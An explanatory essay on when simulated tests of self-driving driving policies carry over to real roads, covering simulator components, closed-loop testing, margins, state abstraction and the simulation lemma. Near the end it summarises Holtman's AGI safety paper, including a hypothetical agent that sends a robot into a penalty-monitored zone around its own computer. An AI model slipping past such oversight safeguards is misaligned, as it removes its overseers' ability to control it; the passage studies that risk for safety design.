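# Why a simulation test of a self-driving car can count as evidence about the road, and when it cannot

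## What a driving simulator contains and what it leaves out

A driving simulator is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, what would happen to a car on a road. Developers of self-driving cars use simulators to test driving software in situations that are rare, or that would be dangerous or expensive to stage with real vehicles. Road testing alone is not enough, because demonstrating a fatality rate like that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026).

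Every simulator leaves out most of the world. Many have no potholes, no low sun and no drivers who wave others through a junction. A developer who approves a car based on a simulated test is assuming that nothing the simulator left out would have changed the result. Judging that assumption requires knowing what the simulator contains and how it runs a test.

### Once round the loop

The software under test is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the car observes into what it does next. The *tested car* is the car the policy drives. An *action* is a command the policy can give, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. A *scenario* is a starting situation and the rules for how everything except the tested car behaves.

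*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a research simulator from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, whose main loop fits in four lines of code. The program loads a scenario and builds the *state* from it: the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights and the layout of the road. It then derives an *observation*, the part of the state that the policy receives, which may be much less than the whole. The policy returns an action, the program computes the next state, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends. Each scenario comes from about nine seconds of recorded driving, cut into steps of a tenth of a second. The first second of the recording provides the starting context, and the simulation runs from there.

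Suppose the tested car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a stationary van is 30 metres ahead. The observation contains those two numbers, and the policy commands braking at 3 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car has travelled just under a metre and slowed to 9.7 metres per second. The next observation contains the new speed and distance, and the policy uses them to set the braking again. If it keeps braking equally hard, the car stops after about 33 rounds, roughly 13 metres from the van.

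This loop is the standard picture in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the entire environment with a single function, *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state *s*′ and the reward *r*, given the present state *s* and the action *a*. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, and nothing else, so a list of numbers can represent a street if it contains that information. An exercise in the chapter illustrates that a driver's actions can be defined in different ways, such as pressing pedals and turning a wheel, applying torque at the tyres, twitching muscles, or choosing where to go.

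The simulator also has a built-in rule, the value function, that gives each outcome a number called the *score*. For the car and the van, the rule might deduct points for a collision and add points for distance covered.

In reinforcement learning, "value function" means something else. The reward is the number received at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards still to come, *G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *R*ₜ₊₂ + … up to the final step. The value of a state is the return that one can expect from it. If a car is doing 50 km/h with a stationary lorry five metres in front, a built-in rule that checks for collisions registers no fault, because the car hasn't hit anything yet. The value of that state is already very low, because no braking or steering can now prevent the crash. The learner's value function is a forecast that changes when the policy changes, whereas the built-in function is part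 of the test and rates what has happened.

### Crude parts and detailed parts

Five parts of a simulator can each be realistic or crude: the tested car's own motion, the other road users, the sensors, the map with its traffic rules, and the score. Developers can often change one part without changing the others. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim runs the camera renderer, the policy and the physics as separate services, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's renderer with a generative video model.

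The crudest way to move the tested car is to place it wherever the policy specifies. *IGDrivSim* (2024) describes Waymax's version of this rule, in which a car at position and heading (*x*, *y*, *θ*) that takes the action (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*θ*) moves to (*x* + Δ*x*, *y* + Δ*y*, *θ* + Δ*θ*). This rule allows a car to slide sideways into a parking space. Waymax also offers a "bicycle" model, in which the policy sets an acceleration and a steering curvature and the car follows the resulting arc. More detailed models add tyres, brakes and the shifting weight of the body.

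Other road users can be *scripted traffic*, which follows a fixed or recorded path whatever the tested car does. A common form is *log replay*, which replays a recording. *Reactive traffic* responds to the tested car. The reactive cars in Waymax keep to their recorded path but adjust their speed using the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from the distance and relative speed of whatever is directly in front. Researchers have also trained generators to produce plausible traffic, and *SimScale* (2025) lists these alongside rule-based traffic.

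Simulators differ most in how they treat sensors. Waymax simulates none and gives the policy boxes for the road users and points for the road, as though a flawless vision system had already detected them. AlpaSim produces camera images. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it first reconstructs a recorded street as a three-dimensional model. At every step, it then places virtual cameras at the tested car's current position, renders the view, passes the images to the policy and moves the car.

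Some simulators are adding detail, but *FlowSim* (2026) draws no images at all. It evaluates end-to-end systems, which learn to go from sensor data to a driving decision, by directly changing their internal representation of the scene, at 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. The time saved is useful only if the altered representation leads to the same decisions as real images would.

A crude map is a set of points along the edges of the road, which is enough to tell whether the car has left it. A detailed map also records which lane leads into which, where the stop signs are and who must give way.

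The score can be as crude as a yes or a no. Waymax registers a collision when two boxes overlap as seen from above. The public leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used simulator, combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. *WorkIng* (2026) applied that score to two driving systems in simulated highway work zones, and the totals differed by only 0.02, although one system had driven more aggressively and the other had committed proportionally fewer infractions. A more elaborate scorer is the "Critic" described in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an AI program that also rates how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels.

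Some of these parts don't have to be simulated. For example, a physical car on a test track can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in software. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify each component of a test separately instead of calling the whole test real or simulated.

### Carcraft

Waymo was willing to use crude parts in its early simulator, Carcraft, which is described most fully in *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, an August 2017 report in The Atlantic. Carcraft showed a roundabout as a line drawing on a road-textured background and another vehicle as a wireframe box. Most simulations skipped object recognition. They gave the driving software a pedestrian's location, for example, instead of raw sensor data to interpret. James Stout, who created Carcraft, defended the shortcut by pointing to separate tests of whether the cars could recognise a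 wide variety of pedestrians.

Waymo put its effort into other parts of Carcraft, which had full models of Austin, Mountain View and Phoenix, down to the kerbs, and models of the physics of each road user. Simulated drivers and cyclists could follow behaviour that Waymo had modelled from its road data, or an engineer could program their exact movements. The software generated 800 scenarios from one four-way stop near Phoenix by varying details such as arrival times, speeds and the length of each stop. About 25,000 virtual cars drove 8 million miles a day. In 2016 they covered 2.5 billion miles, while the real cars drove a little over 3 million on public roads.

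The Atlantic's reporter concluded that for the driving software, a decision in Carcraft is the same as a decision on the road. As evidence, he cited a fall in disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, from 272 in 424,331 miles one year to 124 in 635,868 miles the next. Those figures suggest that the cars improved, but they do not show that Carcraft's results were right, since Waymo was also working on the cars at a test track and on public roads throughout. Dmitri Dolgov, who then led Waymo's software, was more careful. Asked about oil slicks and blown tyres, he said that Waymo could simulate them, but he wondered how realistic to make the simulation and suggested that physical tests might be more worthwhile for some such problems.

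Large developers now simulate much more of the scene. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generative model that produces camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data, even for events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Engineers can control the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users. By August 2026, Waymo was counting its simulated driving in tens of billions of miles.

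### Closed and open loops

The test with the car and the van was a *closed-loop test*, in which the car's actions change what it meets next. In an *open-loop test*, the policy receives a fixed series of recorded observations that its actions cannot change. The tester typically compares the path the policy proposes at each moment with the path the recorded driver took.

The difference matters because errors accumulate in a closed loop. If a policy steers five centimetres too far to the left at every step, an open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path each time and finds an error of five centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off its line after twenty steps, and perhaps in the next lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that open-loop tests evaluate a policy in situations an expert driver got into, rather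 than the ones the policy gets itself into, as closed-loop tests do. Open-loop measures also tend to penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the expert.

Open-loop results can still help predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gathered published results for 15 driving methods, eight of which had complete figures on both an open-loop benchmark (NAVSIM) and a closed-loop one (Bench2Drive). Ranking these eight by the product of three open-loop measures (avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and making progress) gave nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But eight methods is a small sample, and Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so the correlation is not direct evidence about performance on the road.

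Waymo uses "open-loop" for the replay of recorded data in general, because the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does. But by the definition above, a test with replayed traffic is closed-loop as long as the tested car moves under its own policy, even though the traffic is scripted. If the car brakes, it reaches the next junction later and from a different position.

### Wrong verdicts, and the claim to examine

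A closed-loop simulation can still give the wrong result. In a *false pass*, a policy succeeds in simulation but would fail in the same situation on the road. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake 16 metres from the back of a queue. The simulator uses a single value for tyre grip, that of dry asphalt, which allows braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the car stops with about two metres to spare. The real road is wet and allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared, so the car hits the queue at roughly 20 km/h.

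In a *false failure*, a policy fails in simulation but would succeed in the same situation on the road. For example, the tested car slows for a deep puddle. The car behind it replays a recorded drive in which the car ahead did not slow, so it hits the tested car from behind. A real driver would have braked. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this error a false alarm and the opposite error false confidence. A false alarm leads engineers to look for a defect that does not exist, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road.

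The *reality gap* is the difference between a driving policy's results in simulation and its results on the road. Researchers often use the phrase more loosely for any mismatch between simulation and reality, even in how road markings look. But an obvious mismatch may have no effect on the results, while a wrong value for tire grip, which nobody can see on the screen, may reverse them.

The claim to examine is that a simulator can leave out a great deal and still evaluate a driving policy correctly, if what it leaves out would not have changed the outcome. On this view, a test needs only the actions available to the car, their consequences, and a built-in value function to rate the result.

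Whether an omission is harmless depends on the software under test. The colour of a pedestrian's coat makes no difference to planning software that receives only bounding boxes. On a real car, however, camera software has to produce those boxes, and the coat's colour may determine whether it detects the pedestrian. A good result for the planning software is therefore not enough to show that the whole car works.

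Research has so far done more to make simulators realistic than to find out which omissions matter. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 76% try to reduce some mismatch between the simulator and the road. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even reporting more than one kind does not by itself show which mismatches change a test's result.

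### Training, comparing and certifying

How much a simulator has to get right depends on its use. A developer who trains a policy in simulation lets it practise there and adjusts it according to its score. The simulator has to be accurate enough for these adjustments to go in roughly the right direction. Where they go in the wrong direction, the policy ends up worse than it could have been, but a later, better test can still catch the fault.

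*Comparing* two policies requires only that the simulator rank them correctly, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. Suppose policy A crashes four times per million kilometres in simulation and policy B twice, while the true figures are eight and four. The simulator halves both crash rates but still correctly shows that B is safer. The comparison would be misleading if the error favoured one policy, as a simulator with permanently dry roads favours a policy that brakes late.

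To *certify* a policy is to declare it safe enough for the road, which requires the simulated crash rate itself to be accurate. If the limit is three crashes per million kilometres, policy B passes in simulation but should fail, because its crash rate on the road is above the limit.

Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) reports on a survey of testing algorithms by Anthony Corso and colleagues, which separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the likeliest failures, and estimating how probable failure is. Finding any failure is the wrong standard for city driving because, as Corso points out, some pathological situation will always cause a crash. Certification requires the probability of failure, but only one of the nine tools available at the time offered a way to calculate it, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the result.

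## The conditions under which a simulated pass carries over to the road

Whether an omission changes a simulator's verdict depends partly on how the policy drives, as a simple braking test illustrates.

### Two policies on a wet road

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Policy A starts braking 45 metres before the obstacle, and policy B starts 20 metres before it. The simulator has only one road surface, dry asphalt, on which the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A car braking at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/(2*b*) metres. Here that is 225/14, or about 16 metres, so both policies pass.

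Suppose the real road is wet and allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 28 metres to stop. Policy A stops with 17 metres to spare, but policy B is still moving at √(225 − 2 × 4 × 20), or about 8 metres per second (29 km/h), when it reaches the obstacle. Both policies passed in a simulator that left out the reduced braking, but only policy A's pass carries over to the wet road.

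Policy A's *margin* protects it. A margin is the distance, time or braking power that a policy has beyond what the simulated situation required. In the simulator, policy A stopped 29 metres short of the obstacle and policy B only 4 metres short. Policy A had 45 metres in which to stop, which takes braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, while policy B had 20 metres, which takes 5.6. Policy A's pass therefore holds on any surface that allows at least 2.5, whether or not the simulator includes that surface. Policy B's pass fails once the available braking drops a fifth below the simulated level. On ice that allowed only 1.5, policy A would also hit the obstacle, at more than 9 metres per second.

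Different omissions use up the same margin, so a developer who checks them one at a time can miss a combination that uses up all of it. If the real brakes also take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it begins to slow. Policy A still stops on the wet road with about 9 metres left, but policy B hits the obstacle even on a dry road.

### Omissions that are harmless for any policy

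Some omissions are harmless without any margin at all. Let *x* stand for everything the simulator keeps in its state and *y* for something it leaves out. Leaving out *y* cannot affect the result if three conditions hold:

- Once *x* and the action are fixed, the next *x* does not depend on *y*.
- Once *x* and the action are fixed, the score does not depend on *y*.
- The policy chooses its action from *x* alone.

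If the road and the simulator start from the same *x*, the policy receives the same information in both, so it chooses the same action, or chooses among actions with the same probabilities if it chooses at random. The score is then the same, and each possible next *x* has the same probability on the road as in the simulator. The same argument applies to each later step until the end of the drive. The omitted *y* can change in any way without affecting the score.

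In the braking test, air temperature, recent rain and tyre age affect the stopping distance only through grip, so a simulator that stores the true grip at each point of the road can leave them out. The simulator in the example instead fixed the grip at a single value.

Rain also shows why the condition on the policy is needed. If the policy receives camera images, rain can change how the policy drives even when the simulator models tire grip correctly.

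*State abstraction* means replacing a detailed state with a coarser one. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states into blocks so that, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given block. Their algorithm takes a starting division and finds the coarsest refinement of it with this property. If the states in a block also have the same scores, the grouping is a *bisimulation*, which the 2022 survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* also calls a model-irrelevance abstraction.

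A simulator that uses such a grouping can be perfect for testing and still look poor by other standards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator without the static gives every policy its correct value, but it scores badly on predicting everything in the room, because most of what there is to predict is static.

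Bisimulation is a demanding standard, and weaker ones can mislead a tester. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals into one framework and analysed five conditions. According to *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024), those conditions were meant for learning the best policy, and evaluating a given policy needs its own conditions. In the braking test, with 45 metres to go, the best policy does the same thing on wet and dry roads and stops safely on both. A rule designed only to preserve the best policy could therefore treat the two surfaces as the same state. A tester could then no longer use the simulator to find out whether policy B, which brakes later, would stop.

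Exact bisimulation is also rare outside small examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that it groups only identical situations, so it has nothing to group in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. Streets are such an environment, so although a developer can use exact irrelevance to discard the colour of a parked van, most omissions will need another justification.

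### Omissions that are harmless for the policy under test

A less demanding standard requires the simulator to be right only for the policies and scores that the test involves. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this standard using the Bellman operator, which takes any function that assigns a number to each state and calculates a new number for each state. The new number is the expected score of the next step under a given policy, plus the function's average over the possible next states multiplied by a *discount* between 0 and 1, which makes later scores count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and functions if the operator gives the same results in both.

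*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a later version of the idea that is closer to what a driving test needs. It requires only that each chosen policy have the same value in the model as in the real environment. The model may go through the wrong intermediate states as long as the expected total reward is right.

By this standard, the dry-road simulator is a correct model of the wet road for policy A if the score is 1 for stopping in time and 0 for a collision. With the same score, it is incorrect for a set of policies that also includes policy B. It is also incorrect for policy A alone if the score is the distance left in front of the obstacle, because policy A stops with 29 metres left in the simulator and 17 on the road. A claim that a simulator is "accurate enough" is therefore incomplete without the policies and the score it applies to.

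Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and that with enough of both, only a perfect model is left. But the set can stay very large even with many policies and functions. Their formula implies that a model with 1,000 states and ten actions has almost ten million transition probabilities that can vary freely. If the model has to match ten independent policies on 100 independent functions, up to nine million degrees of freedom may remain. Under the 2021 definition, more than one model can be adequate even when the set of policies includes every possible one. Features that do not affect the task, such as the background of an image, can behave in any way in an adequate model.

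Grimm and colleagues show that a model can give the right value for every *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, and the wrong value for a policy that chooses at random. Suppose a car scores one point for every minute of driving and comes to a junction where it can either park, which ends the drive, or continue. If it continues, it ends up either on a loop that leads back to the junction or on an endless road. A policy that always continues scores a point a minute on either route, and a policy that always parks never leaves the junction, so a simulator can have the wrong probability for the loop and still give the right value for both. But a policy that tosses a coin at the junction might park whenever the loop brings the car back, so its value depends on the probability that the simulator has wrong.

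Dann and colleagues claim the opposite, that a simulator with correct values for all deterministic policies is also correct for policies that choose at random in each state. Their proof assumes that the time a policy spends in each state changes in proportion to its mixture of actions. This assumption is false in the junction example, because the chance of parking also determines how often the car comes back. So a simulator checked with a deterministic driving policy may be wrong for a version of the same policy that samples its actions.

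Each software update creates a different driving policy, even if it changes only the distance at which the car begins to brake. A simulator that was adequate for testing the old policy may not be adequate for testing the new one.

A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its verdict on a driving policy is right. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy keeps reaching. They propose training simulators to minimise the largest difference between simulated and real value across a class of policies. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The test was a controlled two-dimensional scenario, far simpler than a street, so the result supports the principle more than it supports any particular method for building driving simulators.

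### Simulators that are harsher than the road

A developer who does not know the grip of every road can set it low in the simulator. If the simulated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in time, a real car that brakes at least as well will also stop in time. A simulator that is never easier than the road can produce false failures but no false passes. The drawback is that policy B would fail in this simulator even if it were meant for a town where the roads are always dry.

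The argument relies on two assumptions. First, at every step, the same action must lead to a result on the road that is at least as good as the simulated one. Second, a car that starts a step in a better position than another must not end it in a worse one, after the policy has responded to its position. The real car starts in the same position as the simulated car, so if both assumptions hold, it is never in a worse one. If the simulated car avoids the crash, the real car must avoid it too. In the braking test, "better" means slower and further from the obstacle, and a car that is braking hard keeps both advantages until it stops.

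The assumptions can fail when there is traffic behind the tested car. Suppose another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In the harsh simulator, the tested car needs 28 metres to stop, and the car behind stops about 4 metres short of it. On the road, the tested car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops in 16 metres. The driver behind needs 34 metres and has only 26, so the cars collide. The simulator's weak brakes made it harder to stop before the obstacle than on the road, but they also gave the car behind more room to stop.

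"Harsher" therefore has to refer to a particular danger. When a setting makes one danger worse and another milder, the developer can run the scenario across the range of plausible settings. The same approach works for the behavior of other drivers if the policy has to pass against every response in a set that includes the one a real driver would make.

### Rankings that survive wrong scores

The difference between two policies' simulated scores equals the difference between their true scores plus the difference between the simulator's errors on them. An error that affects both policies equally therefore leaves their ranking intact. Unequal errors also leave it intact if they differ by less than the true scores do.

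Suppose each policy in the braking test is scored by the distance left when the car stops, with any shortfall counted as negative. Policy A scores 29 metres in the simulator and 17 on the wet road, while policy B scores 4 and −8. The simulator overstates both scores by the same 12 metres because both cars brake from the same speed. It therefore ranks the policies correctly and gets the 25-metre difference between them right, although policy B passes in the simulator and fails on the road. Pass-or-fail scoring would not have shown the difference, because both policies pass in the simulator.

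Policy C slows to 10 metres per second well in advance and brakes hard 10.5 metres before the obstacle. On the dry road it needs about 7 metres to stop and has 3.4 to spare, slightly less than policy B's 3.9. On the wet road it needs 12.5 metres and falls 2 metres short, while policy B falls 8 metres short. B therefore ranks above C in the simulator but below it on the real road. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the simulator's error is larger for B, the faster car, and the two errors no longer cancel.

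If a developer knows only that each policy's simulated value is within some amount *D* of its true value, the ranking of two policies is certain when their simulated values differ by more than 2*D*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use similar reasoning for training. The simulated value of the top-scoring policy may be up to *D* too high, and that of the truly best policy may be up to *D* too low. The top-scoring policy's true value is therefore at most 2*D* below that of the best policy.

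A simulator that correctly predicts the value of the best policy may still rank other policies wrongly. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between several slot machines. If a simulator has to match only the best machine's payout, its figures for the others can be almost anything. A developer comparing two imperfect driving policies would learn nothing from a simulator guaranteed to be accurate only for an ideal driver.

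### The simulation lemma

These arguments don't establish how large *D* can be. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper limit based on the error in a single step. The version here follows Lobel and Parr.

Suppose that each step earns a score between 0 and 1 and that the discount is *g*, so a score *t* steps ahead counts *g*ᵗ as much as one now. The value of a state is the expected discounted total, which cannot exceed 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*). Let *e*ᵣ be the largest error in the score for one step. Let *e*ₚ be the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, measured by the L1 distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states. Half of that distance is the *total variation*, the most by which the simulator and the road can disagree about the probability of any event in the next step.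 The lemma states that a policy's value in the simulator differs from its value on the road by at most

*e*ᵣ/(1 − *g*) + *g* *e*ₚ/(2(1 − *g*)²).

The proof begins with the fact that the value of a state is the score for this step plus the discounted average value of the next state. Write *R*, *P* and *V* for the scores, next-state probabilities and values on the road, and *U*, *Q* and *W* for the same quantities in the simulator. For each state *s*, with sums over all possible next states *s*′,

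*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + *g* Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*) *V*(*s*′)

*W*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) + *g* Σ *Q*(*s*′|*s*) *W*(*s*′).

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract *g* Σ *Q*(*s*′|*s*) *V*(*s*′). The difference splits into three parts:

*V*(*s*) − *W*(*s*) = [*R*(*s*) − *U*(*s*)] + *g* Σ [*P*(*s*′|*s*) − *Q*(*s*′|*s*)] *V*(*s*′) + *g* Σ *Q*(*s*′|*s*) [*V*(*s*′) − *W*(*s*′)].

The scores differ by at most *e*ᵣ. The *V* − *W* term is an average of value differences, so it is at most *gD*, where *D* is now the largest value difference in any state.

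The probabilities in *P* and in *Q* each add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every *V*(*s*′) leaves the part with *P* − *Q* unchanged. The values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − *g*). Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers of size at most 1/(2(1 − *g*)), so this part is at most *g* *e*ₚ/(2(1 − *g*)).

Together, the three limits give

*D* ≤ *e*ᵣ + *g* *e*ₚ/(2(1 − *g*)) + *gD*.

Moving *gD* to the left and dividing by 1 − *g* gives the lemma. The last term contains a square because a longer drive gives the simulator more opportunities to go wrong, and each error can affect more of the drive that remains.

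Suppose the scores are exact, the total variation is 0.0001 per step (so *e*ₚ is 0.0002), and *g* is 599/600. This discount is equivalent to giving the drive a 1 in 600 chance of ending after each step, so that it lasts 600 steps on average. The lemma then allows an error of up to 36 on a scale from 0 to 600, or 6%.

For larger errors, the original lemma gives absurd answers. With a total variation of 0.01 per step, it allows an error of almost 3,600 on the same 600-point scale. Lobel and Parr trace this to the way the proof counts misplaced probability afresh at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the simulator and the road still agree. At least 1 − *e*ₚ/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after *t* steps at least (1 − *e*ₚ/2)ᵗ remains. This leads to a sharper limit,

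1/(1 − *g*) − (1 − *e*ᵣ)/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*ₚ/2)).

For a total variation of 0.01, the sharper limit is 514, compared with 3,600 from the original lemma. For 0.0001, the limits are 34 and 36, so the original is only slightly looser when the error is small.

### Why the lemma cannot certify a car

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a one-minute drive. If the total variation between the simulator and the road is at most 0.0001 per step, the overlap at the end is at least 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or 94.2%, so the probability of a crash during that minute can differ by up to 5.8 percentage points. A car that never crashes in simulation might crash in about one minute out of seventeen on the road.

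A driver who covers 10,000 km a year at an average of 50 km/h and crashes once every ten years has one crash per 100,000 km, which is 2,000 hours or 120,000 minutes of driving. The uncertainty left by the lemma is about 7,000 times this driver's crash probability per minute. The ratio is even larger for fatal crashes, because they are much rarer.

No proof could tighten Lobel and Parr's limit, because they construct two models that differ by exactly as much as it allows. In driving terms, the simulated car continues safely at every step, while the real car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of entering a crashed state that it never leaves. The two cars differ very little at each step, but the real car crashes in 5.8% of one-minute drives.

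Reducing the uncertainty to the driver's own crash rate would require a total variation of about 1 in 72 million per step. Recordings alone could hardly establish this, because the lemma's limit applies to the worst state. The developer would need tens of millions of observations of each kind of situation, including the rare ones.

The bound can be tighter if it counts only the errors that a policy encounters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the worst error anywhere with the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is exact except in one step out of 10,000, where the total variation is 0.0001. By similar reasoning, the crash probability over one minute is then wrong by at most 6 in a million, slightly less than the example driver's 8 in a million. But the developer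 has to know that the simulator is exact in the other 9,999 steps, and an average error can't establish that claim about the structure of driving.

In another respect the lemma is too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for the size of an error. After a tenth of a second of braking from 15 metres per second, the simulated car on the dry road is travelling at 14.3 metres per second and the real car on the wet road at 14.6. A speed of 14.3 has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 on the road, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. Any other difference in speed would also give 2. With a distance that large, the lemma allows almost any difference in value, even though policy A passes in both cases.

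Dann and colleagues suggest that for continuous quantities such as speed, a measure like the Wasserstein distance is often better, because it accounts for how far apart the predicted states are. This is closer to reasoning about margins. If a developer can show that the real stopping distance exceeds the simulated one by no more than 12 metres, policy A's 29-metre margin is enough for its pass to carry over to the road, and the argument doesn't depend on a probability as small as 1 in 72 million. Knowledge of the physics gives an assurance that the lemma could not. Where no such knowledge is available, as with the behaviour of a stranger at a junction, the developer has to measure how often the simulator's pass or fail results are right.

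### From a model to a machine

Engineers in other fields also have to decide when a result from a model applies to a physical object. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) considers this problem for an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level abilities across most tasks. People can change the agent's goals through an input terminal, and Holtman proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. In the second part of the paper, "Proofs, Models, and Reality", he asks what the proof shows about a machine that someone actually builds. He starts from the premise that "any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only".

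Holtman describes two ways to close the gap between a model and reality. Engineers can make the model more realistic, or they can add safeguards that keep the real object within the model's assumptions. For the braking test, they could add wet roads to the simulator or keep the car off the road when it rains.

He illustrates the second approach with a bridge. An engineer simulates many variants of a design under different plausible conditions, and requires the force on every steel part to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, for example 3. This factor is a margin that covers differences between the simulated bridge and the real one. In the braking test, policy A has a safety factor of 2.8, which is the 7 metres per second squared available in the simulator divided by the 2.5 it needs. Policy B has a factor of 1.2. The wet road reduces the available braking by a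 factor of 1.75, so only policy A still has enough.

It is harder to decide whether 3 is enough. Holtman treats the number as the sum of several uncertainties, some much easier to estimate than others. The steel manufacturer can usually say very precisely how much the strength of its beams varies. Past records give some guidance on storms, earthquakes and traffic loads, but the probability of extreme values remains uncertain. Feedback is the hardest to estimate, because wind can make a bridge sway and the traffic on it may react in ways nobody foresaw. Neither analysis nor large numbers of simulations make that risk easy to estimate.

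According to Holtman, engineers settle such questions within a *safety culture*, a shared set of written and unwritten rules for making decisions when science gives no clear answer. The rules specify which simulations and physical tests a design must undergo, and where experts may use their judgement to supply a number. They also reflect a society's values. Holtman observes, for example, that car safety engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. On this account, a simulated pass is a reason to put a car on the road only when there is also an agreed rule about how much margin is enough.

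Holtman's proof covers every possible environment, so nobody has to estimate wind speeds as they do for the bridge, but it treats the agent's computer as something outside the world that nothing can damage. A real computer can lose power, or one of the agent's own robots could break into the room where it stands. His design puts the computer in a separate building, surrounds it with a 5-metre zone monitored by sensors, and penalizes the agent whenever anything enters the zone. The size of the zone is a judgement, like the bridge's factor of 3.

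The penalty works only if the agent predicts it correctly. Holtman imagines a robot painted with pink polka dots, unlike anything in the agent's training data. The agent wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step that the sensors will trigger the penalty, and sends the robot in. He considers this failure unlikely and relatively easy to study in simulation, because it involves a solid object entering a room. He is more concerned about an agent that speeds up a factory without foreseeing that the change will cause an explosion 20 minutes later. Simulations can explore that risk too, but feedback causes the same problem for them as it did in the case of the swaying bridge. Holtman expects the remaining risks to be even harder to assess when the machine deals directly with people, who change their behaviour in response to it while it is learning from them.

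## The car's own actions and how the car responds to them

A policy can affect a drive only through the motion of the tested car, so a simulator can simplify that motion less than it can simplify everything else. An error in how the simulator brakes the car matters in every drive with braking in it, while an error in how it moves one cyclist matters only in drives that involve the cyclist. A braking error also leaves the car in the wrong place at the end of the time step, so the policy then responds to a situation that the real car would not have been in.

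A simulator can misrepresent the car's actions and responses in two ways. It may have the wrong set of actions, either allowing a manoeuvre that the real car cannot make or lacking one that it can. Or it may calculate the wrong response to a command that the real car would accept, for example by leaving out a delay, the weight of the passengers or the limits of the steering motor.

### Impossible and missing manoeuvres

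Waymax's simplest rule lets a car slide sideways into a parking space, which is obviously impossible. A simulator can also allow less obvious impossible manoeuvres if it limits braking and cornering separately, because both draw on the same limited tyre grip. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes this limit as a circle, meaning that the combined force cannot exceed the coefficient of friction multiplied by the load on the tyre. Suppose the road allows a total acceleration of 7 metres per second squared. A car cornering at 5 then has √(49 − 25), or about 4.9, left for braking. A simulator with separate limits might allow braking at 7 and cornering at 5 together, a combined 8.6, so a policy could pass the test with a swerve that the car could not make on the road.

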